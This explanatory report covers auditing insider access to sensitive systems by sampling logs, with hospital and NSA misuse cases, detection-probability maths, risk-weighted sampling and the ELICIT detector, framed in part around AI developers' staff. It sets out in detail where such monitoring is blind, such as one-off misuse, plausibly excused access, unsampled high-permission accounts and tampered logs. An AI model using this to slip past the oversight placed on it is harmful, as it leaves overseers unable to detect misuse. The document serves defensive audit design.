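# Auditing insider access to sensitive systems by sampling, and what it means for AI developers

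## What is an audit of insider access, and why is it needed?

An audit of insider access checks how people have used the access their organisation gave them. Hospital staff can open patient files, police officers can search a database, and engineers at an AI developer can work with code and trained models that outsiders never see. The systems log who opened what, and reviewers later go through some or all of the log to judge whether each person had a proper work reason. Audits are needed because access controls, the rules that decide who may open what, block people without permission but do not stop someone with permission from using it for the wrong purpose.

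### The Florida hospital case

A case from Florida shows that a log can reveal a lot but helps little until someone reads it. *Detecting and Investigating Unauthorized Access to Electronic Health Records*, a booklet by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the US agency that runs the Medicare health insurance programme, describes the case. A hospital business with 22 locations employed a clerk to register emergency-room patients, and his login gave him access to patient files across central Florida. In 2009 a manager of two chiropractic clinics, who volunteered at the hospital, recruited him to find patients who had been in car accidents. The clerk sold the manager their contact details and the circumstances of their accidents, and the manager's staff rang the patients to offer chiropractic and legal services.

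In July 2011 the hospital dismissed the clerk for a separate matter, opening the file of a doctor who had been shot dead in one of its garages. Nobody then checked what other files he had opened, and the manager recruited the clerk's wife, who also worked at the hospital. A month later a nurse complained that a stranger who knew the details of her daughter's traffic accident had phoned to offer a lawyer. The hospital checked the log entries for the daughter's file, found improper accesses by the wife and another employee, and only then went through the rest of the log. CMS says the scheme lasted three years, although its own dates cover about two, from late 2009 to October 2011. *Former Florida Hospital Employee Sentenced To Federal Prison For Data Theft* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2013) dates the start to January 2009, which fits the longer figure better.

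The log held most of the evidence the prosecutors needed. Someone using the clerk's login had viewed summary information on more than 763,000 patients, about 63 times the 12,100 that colleagues in the same job normally viewed. Many of those patients had gone to emergency rooms where the clerk did not work. He had kept most screens open for less than a second, and those he viewed for longer showed accident victims or patients whose files he then looked into further. The log was weaker evidence of who had used the login, because staff shared passwords and the system let one person log in at several computers at once. The hospital therefore had to match the log against payroll records to show that the clerk was on shift at the time. The clerk, his wife and the manager all pleaded guilty. The clerk went to prison for a year and a day, and the manager for four years.

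### Why access has to be wide

In this case, a narrower permission might have been enough. The FBI agent who investigated found that a registration clerk rarely had a business need to see another emergency room's patients, so the hospital could perhaps have limited him to patients in his own. Zhang (2016), in *Learning from Access Log to Mitigate Insider Threats*, calls this the prospective approach, in which administrators decide in advance what each user may do. Under the retrospective approach, they let users act and investigate afterwards.

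Access rules are much harder to write in advance for doctors and nurses. Care is often unpredictable, as the doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) argues, and in a crisis the need for information outranks privacy, so clinicians must be able to bypass the controls. Teams also change faster than anyone can update permissions. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, a study of the access log at the University of Michigan Health System, note that residents and medical students change departments as often as once a week. Malin, Nyemba and Paulett (2011), in *Learning Relational Policies from Electronic Health Record Access Logs*, say such changes make it hard for administrators to write access policies at all. Hospitals therefore let many more people open a given file than have a reason to.

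As a compromise, most electronic record systems include a "break-the-glass" function that lets staff grant themselves emergency access. In Norway, staff came to use it routinely. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* reports that they opened about half of 100,000 patient records this way, and that the 12,298 people who did so were about 45% of all users. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the log of one hospital with such a system and concluded that exceptions were too common to be considered exceptions. They also judged it infeasible to audit the log for misuse, because it was huge and the reasons recorded in it were mostly uninformative. An organisation that chooses to check access afterwards therefore needs a log that is practical to audit.

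Investigators and intelligence analysts also need wide access, since each search turns up the names and numbers that determine the next one. Research engineers need it too, because they cannot list in advance every file they will have to check when an experiment fails. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI developers' employees who use internal models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls, proprietary code and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company can narrow some of this access. OpenAI built a tool that gives researchers time-limited access to the minimum they need, but kept its approach flexible to allow for changing research needs, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. A company can also keep weights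 on a few guarded servers. But the research institute RAND points out that algorithmic insights, the know-how behind the models, are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so a company cannot lock them all in one place.

### Insiders, access records and base rates

An *insider* is someone an organisation has authorised to use a system, such as an employee or contractor. *A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research* (Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo) distinguishes the "traitor", who breaks policy using their own credentials, from the "masquerader", who uses stolen ones. This report counts only the first as an insider, though "traitor" is too strong a word for most of the people in the cases below, who were nosy or jealous. A masquerader will probably behave differently from the account's owner, and software can look for the difference. An insider may look entirely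 normal while misusing a file, because opening such files is part of the job.

An *access record* is a log entry showing who opened, searched, copied or changed what, and when. It may also include a *justification*, the user's reason for the access, either typed freely or chosen from a list. Many logs have no such field. The main attributes in the Michigan log were the time, the user, the patient and a code for the action. Fabbri and LeFevre considered requiring staff to enter a reason each time but thought it would be too burdensome. Without a stated reason, a reviewer has to infer the purpose from other data, for example by checking whether the patient had an appointment with the doctor who opened the file.

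The *base rate* is the share of all access records, or of all users, that involve misuse. These two shares can be very different. At the Florida hospital, one clerk was a tiny fraction of the users but accounted for a much larger fraction of the accesses. The base rate also affects how likely a suspicion is to be correct. Suppose, for illustration, that one record in 10,000 is misuse and that reviewers spot every case but also wrongly suspect 1% of proper accesses. In a million records, they would find 100 real misuses and raise nearly 10,000 false suspicions, so only about one suspicion in a hundred would be correct.

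### Misuse and honest error

*Misuse* is authorised access for a purpose that the organisation does not allow. It need not be malicious. In a 2013 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the inspector general of the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, listed twelve substantiated cases since the start of 2003 of staff intentionally misusing its surveillance systems. Several had spied on partners or former partners. One had queried a foreign country's telephone numbers to help himself learn the language. Another had searched for a former girlfriend's e-mail addresses on his first day with access, and testified that he had wanted to practise.

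Honest error seems to be far more common than deliberate misuse. The NSA released a batch of internal compliance reports on Christmas Eve 2014, and The Intercept (2014) reported that many appeared to concern human error rather than malice. Some errors were serious, such as sending unmasked US telephone numbers to people who should not have had them. Others were merely clumsy, and analysts apparently often targeted their own communications by mistake. In one of the inspector general's twelve misuse cases, a man searched for his own name on purpose to see whether anyone was discussing his travel. The log entries for the mistake and the misuse might look much alike, even though the intent differed.

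This is why a published compliance rate is weak evidence about misuse. These rates mostly count procedural errors, such as a missing approval, a badly framed search, or a wrong date. An agency can cut its error rate sharply with better training and a better search form without reducing the number of people who look up their girlfriends. A careful insider who misuses access may also make fewer procedural errors than honest colleagues do.

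### Four ways to choose what to review

*Full review* means examining every access record in a category, so no misuse escapes review because its record wasn't selected. The Michigan system collected over 4 million access records in one week, and reviewing them at a minute each would take about 1,670 full-time reviewers. Fabbri and LeFevre proposed reducing the number by having software look for a link between user and patient elsewhere in the database, such as an appointment. They could explain over 94% of accesses this way, but at that volume the remainder would still come to as many as 240,000 records a week. Some explained accesses may also be improper. For example, the software accepts the same user's earlier access to a file as an explanation, so a snooper's first visit could explain the second. Full review therefore suits small categories in which a single misuse would do serious harm.

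A *random sample* gives every record the same known chance of selection. Its great advantage is that reviewers can use it to estimate how common misuse is in the whole log. The share they find in the sample is probably close to the share in the log, within a margin that depends on the sample's size, and leaving aside any misuse they fail to recognise. But a random sample is poor at finding any particular event. The Florida clerk's conduct illustrates both points. A sample of one record in a thousand would have had a 0.1% chance of including his look at the dead doctor's file, if he opened it once. The same sample would have included about 763 entries from his bulk viewing if the log held one entry per patient, or about 76 if it held one per screen of ten.

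In *risk-weighted sampling*, the organisation gives riskier records a higher chance of selection, so reviewers spend more of their time where misuse is likely. Because the organisation knows each record's chance of selection, it can correct for the uneven sampling and still estimate the overall rate of misuse. The benefit depends on how well the risks were judged. If the risk score is high for late-night bulk downloads but an insider takes a few files each afternoon, his records are less likely to be reviewed than if every record had the same chance of selection.

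Many organisations review only the records that trigger an alert or complaint. CMS describes patient complaints as the most common way in which unauthorised access comes to light. It also cites a 2013 Minnesota survey in which only about 34% of hospitals and 57% of clinics monitored and audited access in response to alerts from their record systems. Hospital alert rules typically flag an employee who opens the file of a relative or co-worker. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (Hedda, Malin and colleagues, 2018) noted how little research had tested whether these rules identify improper access. At one large academic medical centre, a monitoring system flagged 444 employees in the first seven months of 2018, according to *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*. Counting alerts and complaints cannot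 give the base rate of misuse, because it omits any misuse that prompted neither.

The twelve NSA cases were discovered in different ways, some much sooner than others. Reviews of audit logs uncovered four, one of them within four days. Five came out through the employee's own admission or a polygraph examination, in one instance seven years after the act. Another surfaced because a woman suspected that her lover was listening to her calls and told a colleague; he had been targeting women's telephones for about five years. The inspector general did not explain how the other two were discovered. The share of all misuse that log review catches can't be calculated from these cases, because they include only misuse that somebody found.

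### Logged, selected, recognised

For an audit to catch a given misuse, the system must have logged the access, the reviewers must have selected that record, and the reviewer who read it must have recognised it as misuse. The chance of catching it is the product:

P(caught) = P(logged) × P(selected, if logged) × P(recognised, if logged and selected)

The first factor is *log completeness*, the share of accesses that produced a record. In a simple random sample, the second is the *sampling fraction*, the share of records that reviewers examine. The third is the *recognition probability*. The "if" clauses are needed because the factors may not be independent. For example, an insider who knows how to avoid the log may also be good at inventing reasons for their access.

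Suppose, for illustration, that a log captures 95% of accesses, reviewers read 5% of it, and the recognition probability is one half. The chance of catching a single misuse is then 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 2.4%. Reading the entire log raises the chance to only 47.5%, because more reading cannot recover unlogged accesses or help a reviewer recognise misuse that has a plausible excuse. If such an excuse cuts the recognition probability to one in ten, the chance under full review is 9.5%. The *detection probability*, the chance that an audit identifies at least one of an insider's misuses, is generally higher for an insider who misuses access repeatedly, by an amount that depends on the sample size.

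The known failures happened at different points in this chain. In Florida, the system had logged the accesses and the pattern was obvious, but nobody selected the records for review until the nurse complained. At the hospital that Rostad and Edsberg studied, reviewers could have pulled any record, but the reason given for access was often too vague to judge. Logging can also fail. Ben Salem and colleagues warn that some malicious acts leave no accessible trail, and that a sophisticated insider may attack the log, in which case reviewers could sample only the records the insider had left there.

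## How many access records must be sampled to find misuse?

The sample size an audit needs depends mostly on how often the insider misuses access. For simplicity, the calculations below assume that the log is complete and that reviewers recognise every misuse they read, so the detection probabilities are upper limits for a random sample.

The whole calculation uses the example of an organisation whose 1,000 users together create 100,000 access records a month. Its reviewers read 1,000 of those records, picked at random, so the sampling fraction is 1%.

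### The chance of finding at least one misuse

Let N be the number of records in the log, n the number in the sample, and m the number of misuses. The easiest route is to work out the chance that the sample misses every misuse, then subtract it from one. There are C(N, n) possible samples, where C(a, b) means the number of ways to choose b items from a. A sample that misses every misuse contains only proper records, and since there are N − m of those, C(N − m, n) samples fit that description. Random selection makes every sample equally likely, so:

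P(at least one found) = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

This is the hypergeometric model, the standard one for drawing from a finite pile without putting anything back. A simpler formula comes from taking the misuses one at a time. The first stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N, which is 99% here. If it does, the sample comes from the other 99,999 records, and the second misuse stays out with probability 98,999/99,999, a hair under 99%. Treating every misuse as if its chance of escape were exactly 99% gives:

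P(at least one found) ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^m

With 100 misuses, the two formulas differ by about 0.02 percentage points.

| Misuses in the month | Chance that a sample of 1,000 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95,000 |
| 10 | 9.6% | about 25,900 |
| 100 | 63.4% | about 2,950 |
| 300 | 95.1% | about 990 |

These chances refer to all the misuse in the log, whoever committed it. If 30 insiders commit ten misuses each, the sample has a 95.1% chance of including at least one of the 300. But each insider has only a 9.6% chance of appearing in the sample, so the audit would expose about three of them on average.

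### Choosing the sample size

The last column of the table comes from turning the simpler formula round. For a detection probability c, the sampling fraction has to be:

n/N = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/m)

If c is 95% and m is 10, the fraction is 25.9%. At one minute per record, reviewers would spend about 430 hours a month on that sample, compared with 17 hours for the original 1,000 records.

Aslam, Popa and Rivest (2007) worked on the same problem for elections, where officials recount some precincts to check for tampering. They wanted a formula that an official could use with a simple calculator, and recommended (N − (m − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/m)), rounded up. For the insider with ten misuses, it gives 25,886 records, one fewer than the cruder version. *Planning*, a chapter of an online textbook on audit sampling, uses a computer search to get an exact answer for an auditor who wants to rule out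 a 3% error rate among 1,000 items with 95% confidence. The auditor must check 94 items and find no errors. The election formula also gives 94, and the cruder one gives 96.

Accountants had been working on the problem since at least 1933, when an American accounting journal published an early calculation of this kind of risk. The profession now calls the method discovery sampling. According to AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition*, it suits cases where the auditor expects something, such as fraud, to be rare and wants to know whether it occurred at least once. PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, a page from a US national laboratory, applies the method to surfaces divided into equal squares. The laboratory notes that "accept-on-zero" sampling, in which an inspector passes a batch only if the sample contains no defects, uses the same hypergeometric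 model. One work it cites for this is Bowen and Bennett's 1988 handbook of statistics for managing nuclear material.

The nuclear case suggests a way to choose m. An inspector who can't open every container in a store can work out how many a thief would have to empty to obtain a dangerous amount, then sample enough containers to be likely to find at least one of those emptied. An organisation can likewise set m to the number of files an insider would need to do serious harm. If that number is 50, reading about 6% of the log gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50 accesses. If a single file would be enough, reviewers would have to read 95% of the log for the same chance, and reading all of it would take little more work.

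### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the reviewers read their 1,000 records and find no misuse. If misuse made up a share p of the log, the chance of finding none would be about (1 − p)^1,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the misuse rate is below about 0.3%. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If n records contain no misuse, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

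"95% confidence" here means that if the true rate were 0.3% or more, a clean sample would occur at most one time in twenty. The result is good evidence against widespread misuse. But 0.3% of 100,000 records is 300, so there could still have been nearly 300 misuses that month. If a different person had committed each one, close to 30% of the organisation's 1,000 users would have misused their access.

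A clean sample is even weaker evidence about a single insider. If someone misused their access ten times in the month, the sample would miss all ten about 90% of the time, so a clean result is nearly as likely with such an insider as without one. A security manager who put the chance of such an insider at 20% before the audit should still put it at about 18% after a clean result.

### Estimating a rate is easier than catching an offender

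Small samples work much better for estimating how common something is, provided it is reasonably common. If 5% of records lack a required approval, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 of them, and the estimated rate will have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way. That margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the log, so the same 1,000 records would give almost as good an estimate for a log of ten million.

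The chance of catching an offender depends on the sampling fraction, n/N. If an insider misused access ten times in a log of ten million records, a sample of 1,000 would include at least one of those misuses about 0.1% of the time. An agency can therefore publish an accurate error rate from a small sample and still have almost no chance of noticing a single employee who looks up his neighbours.

When misuse is very rare, a sample of 1,000 records can't even give an accurate estimate of its rate. If ten of 100,000 records involve misuse, the true rate is 0.01%. About nine in ten samples would contain no misuse, suggesting a rate of zero. Most of the others would contain exactly one case, suggesting a rate of 0.1%, which is ten times too high. The reviewers can still set an upper limit on the rate, but they need a far larger sample to estimate it more precisely.

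### How repetition helps

The longer an insider keeps misusing access, the more likely it is that a sample will include one of his misuses. If he misuses access ten times a month and reviewers draw a fresh 1% sample each month, the chance that at least one of his 120 misuses in a year reaches a reviewer is 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70%. After two and a half years, it is about 95%.

This makes a small random sample more useful than the monthly figure of 9.6% suggests, but detection is slow. On average, an insider would commit 100 misuses before one appeared in a 1% sample, which would take ten months at ten misuses a month. An organisation may accept that delay for someone who reads celebrities' medical files out of curiosity, but such a slow check would be useless against someone who copies a secret once and leaves.

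Repeated sampling also helps much less against occasional misuse. If an insider misuses access once a month, the chance of discovery over a year is only 11%. If the insider stops, later samples can't catch the earlier misuse, because reviewers draw them only from new records.

### Sampling records or sampling users

Reviewers could instead pick ten of the 1,000 users at random and read everything each of them did that month. At an average of 100 records a user, they would still read about 1,000 records. But they would catch a given insider only if he was one of the ten, so his chance of discovery would be 1% however often he misused access. Sampling records gives a 9.6% chance of catching an insider with ten misuses that month. Over a year, reviewers who never picked the same user twice would reach 12% of users, while record sampling would have a 70% chance of catching an insider with ten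 misuses a month. The two methods are about equal for someone with one misuse a month.

Sampling users has an advantage over sampling records for estimating how many people misuse access, because misuse is often concentrated in a few users and a sample of records is poor evidence of how concentrated it is. If a log contains 300 misuses, a 1% sample of records will find about three, whether 30 people committed ten each or 300 people committed one each. The three would probably involve different people in either case, so reviewers could not tell whether 30 or 300 people were responsible. Concentration also makes the misuse rate unstable. If one person accounts for most of the misuse, the rate falls sharply when that person resigns, so this month's rate is a poor guide to next month's.

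A random sample of users directly measures the share of people who misuse access, but ten users are far too few. If all ten had clean histories, reviewers could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of users had misused access that month. Although the reviewers would have read 1,000 records, each user counts as only one observation, because a person who never snoops adds 100 clean records at once.

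Reading whole histories still has practical advantages. Some misuse, such as the Florida clerk's bulk viewing, shows up only as a pattern. A reviewer also has to learn what a person's job involves before judging any of their accesses, and can then judge the next 99 quickly. A sensible compromise is to sample records first, then read the full history of any user whose record looks wrong. This keeps the 9.6% chance of finding a first misuse, and when the reviewer finds one, reading that user's history uncovers the other nine.

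### The HagaZiekenhuis case

Dutch hospitals have checked far smaller samples than the one in the example, and the regulator and a court have judged the results. In January 2018 a well-known Dutch person was a patient at HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague. The hospital found that 197 employees had opened the patient's file, 85 of them without authorisation (its first count was 100). The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the hospital checked its logs. Its report, *Toegang tot digitale patiëntdossiers door medewerkers van het HagaZiekenhuis* (2019), confirms that the hospital's policy was to check one randomly chosen patient file every two months.

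The hospital did not start these planned random checks until January 2019. From January to October 2018, it checked the famous patient's file, which had attracted attention because so many people had opened it, and six others that patients or staff had asked it to check.

In 2017, the hospital had 28,500 admissions, 52,000 emergency consultations and 158,000 first outpatient visits. The number of separate files in use is unknown, but if it was 158,000, each file had about a 1 in 26,000 chance of being selected for one of the year's six checks. If staff had improperly opened 1,000 different files, six random checks would have had a 3.7% chance of including at least one of them. If all six checks had found no improper access, the hospital could have said with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 39% of its files had been improperly opened.

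Sampling by file was especially unsuited to the incident that prompted the investigation, because all 85 employees had snooped on the same patient. A sample of files would almost certainly have missed that patient's file and caught none of them, though it would have caught all 85 if it had included the file. A 1% sample of access records would have had at least a 57% chance of including a record from at least one of the 85, assuming each left at least one record.

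In June 2019 the regulator fined the hospital €460,000, partly for weak log checks and partly because staff could log in with just a username and password. The decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019), called one or a few proactive samples a year plainly insufficient for a hospital of that size. The regulator also threatened that if the hospital did not fix the problems within fifteen weeks, it would owe €100,000 for every two weeks after that, up to €300,000. A court reduced the fine to €350,000 in 2021, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of data protection penalties.

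The hospital had defended the number six on grounds of cost, because someone had to go through the log line by line and check whether each user belonged to the patient's treatment team. The first three of five steps took about eight hours a file, and the hospital estimated that a complete investigation took two to three times as long. Under the assumptions above, the hospital would need about 470 checks a year for a 95% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 improperly opened files. The first three steps alone would take nearly 3,800 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs, which is a real expense but a feasible one for a hospital.

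The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported that the hospital asked how many checks would be enough, since neither the law nor the rules gave a number. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens declined to set one in advance. It said that the hospital did not have to check every file that staff had opened within their permissions, but had to show how its method would detect enough of the improper accesses. It accepted the hospital's plan to review every use of the emergency override, a small category, each week.

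The regulator also objected to random selection because it does not focus on the accesses most likely to be improper. That is a fair criticism of random sampling as a way to catch people, and weighting the sample by risk is one response. But the regulator's decisions treat log review almost entirely as a way to detect misuse and do not address its use for estimating the overall rate.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2020) took the same position the next year against another hospital, OLVG. It found that OLVG had taken two broader samples and checked single files eight times in fifteen and a half months, although the hospital's own policy called for a sample every four weeks. One sample covered emergency overrides by nurses and trainee doctors, and its report was a single page of figures and a graph, with no analysis. The other was more thorough and examined unusual use of the override by all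 181 working students the hospital then employed.

### Four years in one patient's file

Such a small sample can miss misuse that goes on for years, as a case at the Bravis hospital in Roosendaal shows. *Ziekenhuis aansprakelijk voor schade door onrechtmatige inzage medewerkster in patiëntendossier* (Oostveen and Rijsenbrij, 2023) annotates the 2022 judgment. A secretary at the hospital was the partner of a patient's former husband. Between June 2014 and June 2018 she opened the patient's file on 79 occasions, leaving at least 345 lines in the log. Her partner wrote a book about the divorce, and she published it. The court concluded that the book's medical details came from the file.

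The hospital's privacy officer did sample the log, without instructions from management. Each month he picked a random day, scanned its entries for matching surnames and other suspicious signs, and chose two patient files from that day to check. If the 79 occasions fell on different days spread evenly over the four years, there was about a 93% chance that he picked at least one of those days. But he also had to choose her file, and if a typical day's list held 1,000 files, the chance that he would ever do so on one of those days was about 0.5%.

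The real chance was probably even lower, because he did not check accesses by staff with unlimited permissions. The secretary had such permissions in her emergency department job until October 2017. Accesses made with those permissions had no chance of being sampled, however many times he repeated the check.

A 1% random sample of all log lines would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one of the 345. At a large hospital that would be a lot of reading, because 1% of the Michigan log is about 40,000 records a week. Reviewing every emergency override would have taken much less work and would also have selected her, since she used the override six times to reach the file.

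The secretary was caught because the patient asked to see the log in July 2018. After the patient's mother and daughters also asked about their files, the hospital investigated the secretary's other accesses and found that she had opened the mother's file once and one daughter's file twice, all in 2015. A 1% sample of access records would have had about a 3% chance of including at least one of those three accesses. The court held the hospital liable both for what the secretary had done and for failing to check the log properly.

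## How should riskier records be given more weight?

Reviewers who take a plain random sample spend nearly all their time checking routine access, such as nurses opening the files of patients on their own ward. Risk-weighted sampling moves some of that time to records that look more suspicious.

### An example with two groups

Suppose the organisation with 100,000 access records a month is a hospital, and its reviewers can still read 1,000 of them. They first divide the log into two groups, using facts a computer can check. The high-risk group contains the 5,000 records in which the user and the patient share a surname or an address, or work in the same department. The other 95,000 records form the ordinary group.

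The reviewers then decide how many records to read from each group. If they pick 500 from each at random, a high-risk record has a 10% chance of selection and an ordinary record has a 1 in 190 chance. They note this probability beside every record they select.

Suppose they find six misuses among the high-risk records and one among the ordinary ones. Seven in 1,000 would suggest 700 misuses in the log, but that is far too high, because half the sample came from a group that makes up only 5% of the log. To correct for this, the reviewers weight each finding by the inverse of its selection probability. A high-risk finding counts as 10 misuses and an ordinary one as 190:

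estimated total = 6 × 10 + 1 × 190 = 250

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator estimates the total number of misuses by adding up 1/π for each one found, where π is the record's probability of selection. A misuse with a 10% chance of selection enters the sample one time in ten and counts as ten when it does, so on average it counts as one. The same is true of every misuse whose π is above zero, so the estimate is correct on average even if the reviewers judged the risks badly.

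The method fails if π is zero. If the reviewers had read no ordinary records, their estimate would have been 60, and no weight could have corrected it. The privacy officer at Bravis left this kind of gap when he skipped accesses by staff with unlimited permissions.

### What the weighting gains and costs

The weighted sample is much better at catching an insider whose misuse falls in the high-risk group, and about half as good at catching anyone else.

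| Insider with ten misuses in the month | Chance of selecting at least one, plain sample | Chance of selecting at least one, weighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| All ten in the high-risk group | 9.6% | 65% |
| All ten in the ordinary group | 9.6% | 5.1% |

Giving riskier records more weight improves the estimate of total misuse when the high-risk group actually contains most of the misuse, but can make it worse otherwise. Suppose the log contains 250 misuses, 60 of them high-risk and 190 ordinary. The weighted estimate then has a standard error (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) of about 190, compared with about 157 for a plain sample. The larger error comes from the ordinary group, where each misuse found adds 190 to the estimate. There is a 37% chance that the sample includes no ordinary misuse, which gives an estimate of around 60, and an 18% chance that it includes two, which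 gives around 440. If 240 of the 250 misuses were high-risk, the standard error of the weighted estimate would be only about 63.

In the case with 60 high-risk misuses, reading about 114 high-risk records and 886 ordinary ones would give the most precise estimate. But that split would cut the chance of catching the first insider in the table from 65% to about 21%, so no split is best for both purposes. An organisation that mainly wants to catch people should probably accept a less precise estimate, provided it reads enough ordinary records to notice if its judgment of which records are risky is badly wrong.

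The method also works with dozens of groups, or with a separate probability for each record based on a risk score. The organisation then needs to set a minimum probability, so that even a record with a very low score can be drawn.

### Why reading only the highest scores is a mistake

Reading only the riskiest records doesn't show how much misuse there is overall. Suppose reviewers rank all 100,000 records by risk, read the top 1,000, and find 30 misuses. They have probably caught more people than a random sample would have, but they would have found the same 30 misuses whether the other 99,000 records contained none or thousands.

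An organisation that reviews only the top-ranked records can't tell whether the ranking works. Finding misuse in 3% of the top 1,000 records would show that the ranking helps if the rate elsewhere were 0.01%, but not if it were also 3%. The problem gets worse if the organisation uses its confirmed cases to improve the scores. A rule that flags matching surnames will turn up people who snooped on relatives, and those cases will seem to justify the rule, while people who snooped on neighbours never enter the data.

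Reviewing only the records scored as riskiest can miss a real insider. In *Validating an insider threat detection system*, Agrafiotis, Erola and colleagues ran their software on a multinational technology company's file-access logs from September and October 2014. The company had 16,000 employees, one of whom had admitted to malicious activity in that period. The software raised 129,797 alerts about 4,129 people and gave 42,420 of the alerts the top severity. The known insider's alerts were only of middle severity, so someone who read all the top alerts would have missed this person.

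The insider did stand out in another way, by triggering twelve kinds of alert in one day. Employees with any alerts averaged about half an alert a day, and nobody else triggered so many kinds in such a short time. But the researchers noticed this when they already knew who they were looking for, so it is unclear whether the same pattern would expose another insider.

Reading some ordinary records at random gives at least a rough check. If the 500 ordinary records in the earlier example had all been proper, the reviewers could have said with 95% confidence that the ordinary group contained fewer than about 570 misuses. That limit is loose, but reading only the top-scoring records gives none. Vanderbilt University Medical Center combines targeted and random audits. Its privacy office audits the records of employees admitted as patients and has broadened its audits to include random ones, according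 to VUMC News' *Reminder access to patient information monitored* (2023).

### Rules about who knows whom

The simplest way to score risk is to use the rules hospitals already have for alerts, which flag staff who open the records of relatives or co-workers. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that applies such rules by linking staff records to the access log. The software also looks for access to the files of neighbours and VIPs. The rules seem sensible because people tend to be curious about people they know.

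Hedda and colleagues tried to evaluate such rules using 8 million accesses from one week in a large record system. They measured how often each high-risk pattern occurred and compared some of the rates with those expected in theory. Certain patterns occurred more often than expected. Five simple, innocent clinical reasons explained between 16% and 43% of the high-risk accesses.

The higher rates could be a sign of snooping, but they could also arise because hospital employees and their families go to the hospital they know, where colleagues then treat them. The 57% to 84% of accesses without one of the five reasons were not all misuse, because a longer list of reasons would presumably have explained more. A hospital would have to investigate a sample of the accesses a rule flags to learn how often the rule is right, and a sample of the others to learn how much misuse it misses.

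### Setting aside accesses that have an explanation

These rules pick out accesses that look suspicious, whereas Fabbri and LeFevre's software picks out accesses with a good reason. It finds a link between the patient and the user, which can have several steps, such as from the patient to a doctor and then to a nurse who works with that doctor.

Most of the accesses that the software could explain were repeat accesses. A basic set of explanations covered 90% of all accesses but only about 11% of first accesses, when a user opened a patient's file for the first time in the week's log. Appointments usually name only the main doctor, so nurses had no recorded link to the patient. The researchers therefore used the software to group staff who opened the same patients' files. An appointment with one member of a group could then explain an access by another. With groups and additional hospital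 data, explanations of this length covered 73% of first accesses on the test day.

Looser explanations are also more likely to excuse misuse. To measure this, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses, each pairing a random user with a random patient. At one level of grouping, about 93% of the accesses that the software explained were real. When they added laboratory, medication and radiology records, the figure fell to 66%, so the software explained roughly one fake access for every two real ones.

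Even that test was probably too easy. The average user opened the files of about 40 of the 124,000 patients that week, so a user and a patient paired at random would seldom have any connection. Real snoopers often have a connection to the patient. For example, a nurse who looks up a colleague being treated on her own ward could easily pass as a member of the treatment team.

An unexplained access is also only weak evidence of misuse. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesiology and a team of nurses who help with drips throughout the hospital. The nurses had good reasons to open files, but the database did not record those reasons. A follow-up paper, *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and Lefevre, 2013), added patients' diagnoses as a source of explanations.

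The method is therefore better for grouping records than for deciding which ones to ignore. A hospital could sample unexplained accesses heavily and explained ones lightly. It should also put repeat visits in the same group as the first visit, so that an improper first access doesn't cause later ones to be classed as explained.

### The ELICIT test

Other systems score people by how they behave. Maloof and Stephens (2007) tested one, ELICIT, on the internal network of a large organisation. It tracked how staff searched for, browsed, downloaded and printed documents, then compared each person's activity with their own past activity and with that of their colleagues.

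ELICIT had 76 detectors, each for one kind of suspicious activity. One raised an alert when someone searched for a sensitive term such as "proprietary", and another when someone sent a document from their own office to a printer on a different floor. A Bayesian network, a model that combines evidence using probabilities, turned the alerts into a threat score for each user, and ELICIT flagged users who scored above 0.5. Three experts supplied many of the network's probabilities.

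The log contained no known misuse, so a separate team acted out thefts based on real cases, using their own accounts. An intermediary inserted these events into the log one scenario at a time and told the developers only the month. ELICIT flagged the pretend insiders on 16 of the 19 days they were active, a detection rate of 0.84. On an average working day it also flagged 23 of the 1,548 active users, a false-positive rate of 0.015.

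The 19 days came from only six runs of the scenarios, so they were not 19 independent tests. ELICIT flagged the insider on at least one day in five of the six. The researchers also excluded two other runs because a wrong network setting had sent the traffic around their sensors. In practice those runs would count as failures, so ELICIT caught the insider in five runs out of eight.

The only run that ELICIT missed entirely was one in which the insider took software from an internal repository. It ranked this person only 149th on one day and 238th on the other, because its developers had built detectors for documents but none for that server. Administrative staff made up 10% of users but accounted for 39% of false alarms, because their jobs involved a lot of activity across many departments.

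### How many flags are correct?

ELICIT's false-positive rate of 1.5% sounds low, but the base rate of misuse is usually far lower. Let b be the base rate among users that day, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a flagged user is an insider:

P(insider, if flagged) = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

With one insider among 1,548 users, ELICIT would produce an average of 0.84 correct flags and about 23 false ones on a day when the insider was active, so only about 3.5% of its flags would be correct. If the insider was active on just one of a month's 20 working days, about 0.2% of the month's flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct on the day the insider was active, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or fewer than one honest user flagged a day.

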